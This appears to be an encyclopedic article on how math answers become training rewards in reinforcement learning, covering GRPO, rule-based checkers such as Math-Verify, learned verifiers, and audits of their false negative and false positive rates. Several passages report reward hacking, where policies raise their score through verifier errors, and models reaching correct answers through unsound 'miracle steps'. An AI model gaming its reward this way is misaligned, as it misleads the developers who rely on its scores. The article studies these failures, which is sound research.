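# Rule-based answer matching and learned verifiers as rewards for math reasoning

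## How a math answer becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a machine can check the result. In mathematics, the model writes out a solution, and a checker compares the final answer with a known correct one. The outcome becomes a number, the reward, which training tries to increase. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that RLVR now underlies most open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The checker can be an ordinary program that compares strings and simplifies expressions, or a second neural network that reads both answers and decides whether they agree. Both make mistakes, mostly of different kinds, and the model being trained learns from those mistakes too.

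### The training loop

Suppose a training problem asks for the probability that two fair coins land the same way up. The training set stores the problem with its reference answer, 1/2. The language model being trained, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, receives the problem and generates a group of complete responses, or rollouts. The policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. Some end in 1/2, some in 0.5, and some in 1/4. A verifier, which is anything that turns a response and a reference answer into a reward, gives each rollout a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make text like the rewarded rollouts more likely and text like the others less likely, and the process repeats with the next problem.

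The training run behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 16 responses per problem and 32 problems per step, for 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million responses to grade, too many for human graders. DeepSeek's prompts for math problems asked for the final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. Responses that kept their reasoning inside designated tags earned a second, equally weighted reward.

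The algorithm that turned those verdicts into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its central quantity is the advantage of each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and the standard deviation (std) are those of the rewards in its group, the rollouts for the same problem. In words: take the rollout's reward, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in that rollout, and a negative one pushes it down. (GRPO also caps how much a single update can gain from moving the policy, and it penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model.)

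If the verifier accepts 4 of 16 rollouts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts only one, that rollout gets +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The advantages always sum to zero, so a rare success on a hard problem gets a strong positive push, and a rare failure on an easy problem gets an equally strong negative one. If all sixteen verdicts agree, every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, says of a group in which every guess is wrong, "There is no learning signal whatsoever." The method therefore needs a policy that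 already gets some problems right some of the time.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, keeps the comparison within the group but drops the division by the standard deviation. In the 4-of-16 case, this leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, of which 40 have the correct final answer, and a verifier with made-up error rates checks them:

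| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Answer is wrong | 6 (false positives) | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects (10 of 40, or 25%). The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (6 of 60, or 10%). Recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts (30 of 40, or 75%), which equals 1 − ρ⁻. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct (30 of 36, or 83%).

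A verifier's precision also depends on the policy. If a verifier accepts 75% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the policy gets 80 of 100 answers right, the verifier accepts 60 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so its precision is 97%. With the same verifier and a weaker policy that gets 20 right, precision falls to 65%. A precision figure from one model's outputs on one set of problems therefore does not carry over to another model or another set, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

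### Rule-based checkers, learned verifiers and reward models

A rule-based checker is a program that first extracts the final answer, either by looking for the box or, as *Tulu 3* (2024) did for grade-school word problems, by taking the last number in the response. It then normalizes the answer, removing differences of notation that do not matter, and compares it with the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of such programs, includes a typical cascade of three tests. The first checks whether the two strings are identical, the second checks whether the two values agree to within one part in ten thousand, and the third uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check whether the two expressions are equivalent. In the coin problem, "0.5" fails the first test and passes the second. An answer of "one half" probably fails all three, unless someone wrote a rule for it.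 The checker takes little compute, and it gives the same result every time if the software setup is fixed. The audit had to pin the version of one parsing component because results differed between versions, and it cut off each check after five seconds.

A learned verifier is a neural model that does the comparison instead. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes the question, the full response and the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Because the model reads the response as text, it can find the answer amid abandoned attempts and can match "alpha" to α, or "one hundred" to 100, without a rule for each. Some learned verifiers are general language models with a suitable prompt, and others have had extra training on answer comparison. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sorts the 13 models it tests into these two groups. *Aligning Language Models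 with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a prompted judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that is given the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, and replies YES or NO. The researchers withheld the policy's reasoning to avoid biasing the judge. They used this judge for trivia and science questions and kept a rule-based checker, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, for the math sets. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative verifiers, which output only the verdict, from generative ones, which write out their reasoning first.

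Reward models, like learned verifiers, are neural networks that score responses, but they often have no reference answer and must score from the problem and the response alone. Older papers call these models verifiers too. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether a candidate solution was correct, then had a language model write many solutions and kept the one with the highest score. *V-STaR* (2024) calls the same model an outcome-supervised reward model, which is the clearer name. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole response, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the first kind of reward as arriving once, at the last token, and the second as arriving at the end of every step.

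The distinction is not always clear. GRPO was first used with learned reward models, which the DeepSeek researchers trained on labels that came from checking final answers against known ones. The reference answers therefore influenced the reward only indirectly. When scoring, the reward model had to judge whether a solution was correct, which is harder than checking whether two answers match.

### Where the method came from

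Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, named the practice of rewarding a model for correct answers and made it one stage of a general training pipeline in 2024. Earlier work, which it credits, had used the practice for math alone. Tülu 3 kept the existing setup for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned nothing. Training used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, on about 30,000 prompts covering math and precise instruction-following. The gains were small. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model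 stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward gave worse results on GSM8K than using the verified reward alone.

DeepSeek-R1 made the method widespread. As the first stage, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a raw language model, using reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and no human-written solutions to imitate. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. DeepSeek used learned reward models only for general conversation, because it had found them prone to exploitation in large-scale training. In September 2025, the Ohio State computer scientist Huan Sun said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that "almost all work in 2025 so far" on reinforcement learning for language models might owe something to R1.

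### What the reward measures

The advantage formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, r_i, so an answer's correctness affects the update only through them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an ideal verifier, which is always right but usually too expensive or impossible to build, from the imperfect one used in its place. Training maximizes the average reward from the imperfect verifier. The average reward the ideal verifier would give is called the oracle reward, which researchers can track during training if they have a trusted judge to supply it. If the training reward climbs while the oracle reward stays flat or falls, the policy is probably raising its score through the verifier's errors, which is called reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

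Rule-based matchers and learned verifiers normally check only the final answer, so even one that makes no errors can reward flawed reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade solutions to 146 competition-style problems from two models trained on final-answer rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models got 117 of the answers right, but the graders found the reasoning sound in just under half of those (58). On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the models produced 13 correct answers, none with a sound solution. A single unjustified step was enough to fail a solution, and olympiad problems may well invite such failures because it is often possible to spot a pattern in small cases and guess the correct general answer. The share of sound solutions might be higher on an easier mix of problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025),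 which used Claude as the grader instead of people, reports flawed reasoning in about 26% of correct responses from a 7-billion-parameter math model.

Training does not necessarily correct flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used a language model to grade the reasoning behind correct answers. Grades were lowest for problems the policy rarely solved at the start, and they stayed low throughout training for problems it failed to learn. This is consistent with the update, which reinforces every token of an accepted rollout equally, including those in lucky guesses and dead ends.

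Guo and colleagues treat these cases as a sign of reward hacking. In a sense they are, but the verifier made no error, because its task was to decide whether two answers agree, and they do. Gupta and Joshi observe that whether such a response is a false positive depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Designers usually reward final-answer correctness. By that standard, a correct answer supported by a bad argument belongs in the top row of the table above, and the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ do not reflect the bad argument.

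Answer matching doesn't work for proofs, since a theorem has no final answer to look up. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on final-answer rewards still often wrote invalid proofs, and often approved invalid proofs when asked to check them. They trained a separate model to read a whole proof, list its problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, and used that score as the reward. This model is a reward model in the sense above because it works without a reference solution, so it has to judge the mathematics itself.

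## Rule-based checkers and the correct answers they reject

A rule-based checker, the simplest kind of verifier, can grade problems that have a final answer. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one because the policy wrote it in a form that no rule covers. Measured false negative rates range from about 5% of correct answers on standard math problems to 65% on general science questions, depending on the checker.

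### One answer written five ways

In the coin problem, the reference answer is 1/2. Datasets usually store it in LaTeX, the markup language that mathematicians and language models use for formulas, as `\frac{1}{2}`. Suppose that five rollouts find the right probability and box it in five different ways:

- `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction in larger type
- `\frac{1}{2}.`, with a full stop at the end
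- `0.5`
- `\frac{2}{4}`
- `one half`

The checker first has to find the answer in the response. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a popular open-source checker, tries a list of search patterns in order, from the most specific answer formats to the vaguest. If a pattern matches several times, it starts with the last match. It keeps the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. Of the five answers, "one half" is the most likely to fail at this step, because it is written in words and the patterns look for numbers and formulas.

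Boxing an answer makes it easy to find only if the checker looks for boxes. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to require a fixed closing sentence instead ("Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."), and a model that ended any other way got no credit. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 percentage points when staff replaced the old checker and regraded all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, which the staff attributed to those models' habit of boxing answers. The models had not changed, so the average gain came entirely from the new checker, including some from repairs to its later steps.

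Next, the checker normalizes the extracted string. Math-Verify removes LaTeX commands that affect only appearance, tidies spaces and dots, turns 10% into 0.1, and repairs some malformed expressions, such as `frac13`. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of a checker from a Hong Kong research group, gives an example in which 1/2 becomes `\frac{1}{2}`. The first two answers on the list become identical to the reference if one rule turns `\dfrac` into `\frac` and another deletes a final full stop. If either rule is missing, the answer it would have fixed still differs from the reference by one character and has to be matched in a later step.

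Developers leave some rules out on purpose. When Math-Verify supplies a training reward, Hugging Face recommends turning off its repairs of malformed expressions and its small formatting fixes, so that the policy earns a reward only for valid LaTeX. That seems sensible if the aim is to teach a format, but the checker will then reject some correct answers.

The third step compares the two answers as numbers, so the 0.5 on the list passes. With a reference of 1/3, the answer 0.33333 passes because it is within one part in ten thousand, but 0.333 does not. Not every checker includes this step, and the user may not know which kind is running. PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks, provides a reward parser for MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The parser compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed, and otherwise compares them as strings after removing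 whitespace. The same training code could therefore reward 0.5 on one machine and reject it on another.

If an answer is still unmatched, the checker passes it to SymPy. A parser translates both LaTeX strings into SymPy expressions, and SymPy subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is zero, the answers are equal. This is how 2/4 matches 1/2 and x + y matches y + x. Most failures happen in the translation. The leaderboard's old parser read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0, and it extracted nothing from intervals and matrices.

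Simplification can also take a very long time on awkward expressions, so checkers impose a time limit. Some grading scripts stop after one second and score the answer as wrong, which means a correct answer can fail only because the machine was slow.

### Answers that need the question

Rules miss some equivalences that a person would accept, such as 90° for 0.5π when the question asks for an angle, or 180 minutes for 3 hours. Both examples come from Huang and colleagues. Normalization can make such cases worse. A checker that drops units, as Math-Verify does when it turns "10 cm" into 10, compares 3 with 180, and one that deletes the degree sign compares 90 with about 1.57.

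A programmer could add conversions for common units, but the right verdict still depends on the question. If a problem asks for the number of minutes, a bare "3" is wrong even if the arithmetic behind it is sound. Notation causes similar problems. In another of Huang and colleagues' cases, the question asks how many crossing points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon have. The reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of n, and the response gives the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A parser without a rule for this notation probably reads the reference as a variable called C_n raised to the fourth power.

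Sometimes a checker should reject an equivalent answer. By default, Math-Verify rejects the response 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), even though both describe the same set of numbers. Otherwise, if the problem was to solve an inequality, a policy could learn to earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. Math-Verify accepts the opposite case, where the reference is the inequality and the response is the interval. Users can turn the restriction off, but a policy could then earn the reward by copying.

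### An audit that needs no graders

Measuring false negatives usually requires someone to judge which of the rejected answers were correct. Esther Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids this by applying 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and covered rarer forms such as sets and intervals. Some rewrites, such as adding a line break after the answer, preserve the meaning by construction, so a checker that rejects one has made a false negative. Others, such as shifting a number by one, change the meaning, so a checker that accepts one has made a false positive.

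Four checkers returned a total of 307,420 verdicts. The first was the string normalizer from DeepSeek's math research, which only cleans and compares text. The second was the three-test cascade described earlier (identical strings, close numbers, equivalent expressions). The other two were Math-Verify in its default mode, which extracts LaTeX, and Math-Verify in a mode that extracts only plain expressions such as 1/2.

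Both modes of Math-Verify rejected the coin answer, `\frac{1}{2}`, when a full stop followed it, and the plain mode also rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}`. The string normalizer rejected about a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, a group that includes writing 1/2 as 0.5. Math-Verify's LaTeX mode accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, such as 2/4, while its plain mode and the string normalizer rejected them all and the cascade crashed on every one.

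Overall, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. That range compares different tests, though, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite that it claims to handle. The string normalizer makes no claim about sets or unreduced fractions, so its failures there did not count against it. Scoring all four on the same 31,266 pairs, with the audit's own figures for the excluded kinds, changes the picture:

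| Checker | Accepts, among rewrites it claims to handle | Accepts, among all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Three-test cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX mode | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain mode | 53.8% | about 42% |

The simplest program's apparent lead disappears, and it also disappears if the synthetic answers are left out, in which case the string normalizer scores 87.8% and the cascade 88.3%. A wide gap remains between two settings of one library, which gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. Papers that report a model's accuracy rarely mention such settings.

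Xin finds that whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX mode and 74.1% of those of its plain mode. Xin argues that most of these errors need only better string cleanup, which is much easier than fixing the LaTeX parsing problems that earlier explanations blamed. The 93% partly reflects the test's design, though. Whitespace and punctuation rewrites make up half of the test pairs because they can be applied to any answer, while few answers are sets. The LaTeX mode rejected 37.5% of set rewrites and 37.2% of whitespace and punctuation rewrites. A policy that often answers with sets would therefore run into set failures, which are harder to fix, more often than the audit's totals suggest.

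The audit also separates rejection from coverage, the share of inputs on which a checker returns any verdict. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, and its errors were all rejections. The cascade returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the pairs but was right on all of those, so its only failures were crashes. It crashed on every unreduced fraction and every set, which looks more like a parser that did not work with the installed software than like difficult mathematics. The distinction matters for repairing the checker, but a crash and a rejection have the same effect on a policy in training if the code turns a crash into a reward of 0.

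### How often checkers reject real responses

Xin's audit does not give a false negative rate for training, because policies do not produce the rewrites in equal numbers. Huang and colleagues measured a false negative rate on responses that models wrote. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, collected two responses to each problem, and asked GPT-4o whether each final answer matched the reference. On a sample of 1,000 responses, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

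Three rule-based checkers then graded the responses of one strong open model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The first is a string matcher that comes with verl, a framework for reinforcement learning. The other two, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Hugging Face, also parse LaTeX. Almost no wrong answers got through, and the lowest precision in any combination was 98.8%. Recall was lower:

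| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl string matcher | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen checker | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues report for rule-based verifiers in their introduction is for the string matcher alone, as is the low of 78%. The checkers that parse LaTeX miss about half as many correct answers. They still do poorly on Skywork-OR1, the most difficult set, and all three checkers do badly outside mathematics. On a set that includes physics and finance questions, recall was 35% for the string matcher, 47% for Math-Verify and 58% for the Qwen checker.

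Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. With Math-Verify as the checker, the models that reason at length averaged 92% recall, well below the weaker models in the study. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models solve harder problems with more complex answers, which the rules are more likely to reject. If so, the checker will reject a larger share of a policy's correct answers as the policy improves during training. But the study compared different models, which also differ in how they write, so difficulty may be only part of the cause.

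*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a much larger audit, reports a figure that looks far worse, with 38.5% of the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected judged correct. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to generate four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training frameworks, had marked wrong. Two language models then graded these again, and the 87,000 answers that both models accepted were counted as correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

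Over 38% of the responses the checker rejected were correct, though the paper's abstract describes this figure as a share of all model-generated responses. The false negative rate, as defined earlier, divides by the number of correct answers instead. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If nearly all of them contained a box, the checker accepted roughly 770,000, and the 87,000 it wrongly rejected are about 10% of all the correct answers. Missing boxes would raise the rate somewhat. A rate of 10% fits the other measurements much better than 38% does. It lies within the range that Huang and colleagues found, and Gupta and Joshi cite a separate test on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4%.

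A developer can still use the 38.5% to estimate what share of rejected answers a second check would recover. The share varied by source and was above half for CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the errors by cause. The most common cause was natural language in either the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Whitespace dominates Xin's count instead, probably because Xin wrote the variants by rule, while Xu and colleagues used whatever a model produced. Cleaning up strings would help with some of these errors, but no list of rules covers every way of phrasing an answer in words.

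Before testing a repair, Xu and colleagues also regraded the rollouts of two policies during training. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts, so it rejected an even larger share of the correct ones. This is more than the audit of fixed responses would predict. One reason may be that the training set contained 5,000 problems that earlier models had rarely solved. A problem can look unsolved because the checker rejects correct answers to it, so filtering for difficulty can select the problems that the checker grades worst.

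By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems for one policy and 50.5% for the other had produced at least one false negative. This share is cumulative over 96 attempts per problem, so it cannot fall. Xu and colleagues interpret its steady rise as a sign that the policies were exploring formats the checker could not parse. They may be right, but the share could also have risen without such exploration.

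### Wrong answers that pass

Rule-based checkers have high precision because they are strict, so rules that make them more lenient can lead them to accept wrong answers. Some grading scripts allow for percentages by comparing a response with the reference, the reference divided by 100, and the reference multiplied by 100. When the reference is 0.5, such a script also accepts 50. A script that drops units compares only the numbers, so when the reference is "3 hours" it accepts "3 minutes" and rejects "180 minutes".

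Xin found the clearest case in the cascade's numeric test, which accepts a number within one part in ten thousand of the reference, so the tolerance grows with the reference. For a reference of 1,000 it is 0.1, so 1,001 fails. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes, and for 1,000,000 any answer within about 100 passes. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward, for an overall acceptance rate of 16.0%. The other three checkers rejected every one. An average rate hides this pattern. A competition like AIME, whose answers run from 0 to 999, never triggers the error, but a set of counting problems with large answers could trigger it all the time. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove this error.

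A checker can also apply its rules correctly and still give the wrong reward because the reference answer is wrong. Suppose the dataset stored 1/4 for the coin problem. All five correct rollouts would then earn nothing, however the policy wrote them, and a rollout that made the mistake leading to 1/4 would earn the full reward. Training on both errors would push the policy toward the mistake.

Little is known about how often reference answers in math data are wrong. Xu and colleagues found three problems with wrong references when they regraded responses, but they looked only at rejected responses, so they would have missed any wrong reference that the model matched. Huang and colleagues' precision figures don't account for wrong references either, because they told GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference and not to solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers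 collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. These had been rejected because either the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check failed, so the figure is at best an upper limit on the share that bad references explain.

### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

Guo and colleagues' graders, as described earlier, found unsound reasoning behind many correct answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked more closely at how a model reaches a right answer by a wrong route. Four annotators studied solutions from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after training on final-answer rewards, and sorted the faults into six types:

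| Fault | What the solution does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x, for example, without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and asserts the rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumps to the correct expression without deriving it | 21 |
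| Unverified assumption | Assumes, say, that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case the problem needs | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution had three of these faults. The problem was to find every pair of functions that satisfies a given equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then gave the right pair without deriving it and checked it only for n = 1. It then made a miscalculation that did not affect the answer and declared the pair the only solution.

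Mang and colleagues suspect that miracle steps come partly from memory. They made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would succeed about 6% of the time, so the model had some information about the answers before reasoning. The 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of fault. That gap is consistent with memorization, but it rests on few cases, and a model might also narrow down an answer from cues in the question.

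On AIME 2024, counting every correct answer instead of only those with sound reasoning raised the model's score by 31.2 points. Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of 29 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These questions invite shortcuts, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

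Refining the answer matching cannot catch these faults, because the evidence is in the text that the checker discards. Mang and colleagues instead trained a neural model to read the whole solution and score it against criteria specific to the problem. With its scores as the reward, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the policy solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%.

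## Learned verifiers and their accuracy on fixed test sets

A learned verifier can match "one half" to 1/2 without a rule for it, but it can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Researchers estimate how often it makes these errors by running it on fixed sets of labeled answers. The results depend heavily on the set. GPT-4o, for example, scores 93% on one and 64% on another.

### Three designs

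The simplest learned verifier is a general language model with a prompt. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* prompts OpenAI's o3 with the problem, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and o3 outputs "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". This verifier needs no training, so a developer can switch to a stronger model as soon as one comes out.

xVerify is a discriminative verifier, a family of small models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters whose only output is the verdict. General-Verifier is a generative one. It has 1.5 billion parameters, and it writes out a chain of reasoning before it commits to a verdict. That gives it room for algebra. To match n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 with the number of ways to choose 4 corners out of n, a model has to expand the second expression, and xVerify has to manage this without writing any of it down. A prompted judge can work either way, depending on the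 model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, ran all three designs with a limit of 8 output tokens. xVerify still returned verdicts, but General-Verifier and the prompted models that reason first returned no valid ones.

Every design depends on the reference answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed it from the prompt in *VerifyBench*, a different test set with the same name, and had the same models grade the same responses. This left the models with the harder job of a reward model. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

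Developers also choose whether the verifier receives the whole response or only the final answer. A whole response from a reasoning model is long (4,553 tokens on average in Li and colleagues' set) and full of abandoned attempts. Verifying only the final answer takes less compute, but the answer must first be extracted, which is one of the steps where rule-based checkers fail.

A verifier's compute use matters because training needs so many verdicts. Each training step in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used 256 problems with 32 rollouts each, which made 8,192 responses to grade. Yan and colleagues estimate that a verifier that writes out its reasoning uses about as much compute as generating the rollouts. To limit compute, Huang and colleagues considered only verifiers of up to 7 billion parameters and ran them only on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Total parameter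 count can overstate the compute a verifier needs, however. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that served as a verifier in the Meta runs just described, has about 120 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

### How developers train a verifier

To build a verifier, developers usually collect responses that many models wrote to questions with known answers, label each response as correct or incorrect, and fine-tune a small model to reproduce the labels. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the labeled verdict more probable, given the question, the reference answer and the response. A discriminative verifier learns to output a one-word verdict, while a generative verifier also needs examples of reasoning to imitate. To get a 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier that overthinks less, Huang and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, which samples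 many pieces of reasoning, discards those that reach the wrong verdict and trains on the rest.

Most training labels for learned verifiers come from a stronger model, because people are too slow to label hundreds of thousands of responses. xVerify learned from about 190,000 examples. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe xVerify as a way of training smaller models to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments, and they group General-Verifier with it.

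Liu and colleagues' own verifier, CompassVerifier, comes in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They began with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models graded each response without reasoning, and Math-Verify also graded those from several math datasets. If all the grades agreed, the researchers discarded the response as too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3 then graded each remaining response several times, with a different prompt each time. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training set with that verdict as its label. People labeled the disputed responses, and most of the valuable cases among these became the test set, VerifierBench.

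This filter removes DeepSeek-V3's unstable judgments but keeps its consistent mistakes. To find some of these mistakes, experts rechecked 5,000 labeled examples and recorded why the models had gone wrong. The researchers grouped the reasons into more than 20 types of error and wrote templates for new training examples of each type. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference answers in one to three equivalent forms, for instance by moving a square root out of a denominator. Together, the two additions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%, and each added more than 2 points when used alone. An algebra program checked the rewritten formulas, so a program can match all of them once it has parsed them. These formulas probably teach the verifier less about answers such as "180 minutes", where the difficulty lies in the question.

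### Grading the answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues, whose comparison of three rule-based checkers appeared earlier, tested learned verifiers only on the leftovers. These were answers from the same 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Math-Verify had marked wrong. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Averaged over four math datasets, the results were:

| Verifier | Design | Precision | Recall |
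|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Prompted | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Prompted | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Huang and colleagues' own, 1.5B | Trained, generative | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-0.5B | Trained, discriminative | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| xVerify-3B | Trained, discriminative | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Trained, generative | 0.90 | 0.86 |

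Random guessing had a precision of 0.17, so about 17 of every 100 leftover answers were correct. General-Verifier accepted about 15 of those 17 and about 2 of the 83 wrong answers. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted about 8 of the 17 and 4 of the 83. Its false positive rate was only about 5%, but its precision was low because so few of the answers were correct. The bigger problem is that it rejected about half of the correct answers, which had already been rejected once.

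Training clearly helps in this comparison, but two features of the setup favor the trained verifiers. First, their prompts included the original question, which Huang and colleagues describe as an improvement on the earlier prompt, so the untrained models apparently didn't see it. Some pairs of answers can't be judged without the question, as the angle and unit examples showed. Second, the labels came from GPT-4o, whose judgments xVerify learned to copy, so xVerify may well repeat GPT-4o's systematic mistakes and have them marked correct.

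### Why Math-Verify scores 67% on one test

Yan and colleagues' test set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people labeled every response. GPT-4o graded 93.15% of the responses correctly and Math-Verify 66.95%, compared with 50% for a program that rejects every response.

Much of the 26-point gap between the two verifiers comes from the kinds of answers in the test. This helps explain why Math-Verify did so much worse here than its 93% recall on ordinary math datasets would suggest. The reference answers are split equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and strings of text. Math-Verify scored 85.6% on numbers and 75.6% on expressions, but 55.0% on multiple choice and 51.6% on text. The last two scores are barely better than rejecting everything, because a formula parser has little to work with in such answers. On numbers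 and expressions alone, the gap shrinks to 12 points.

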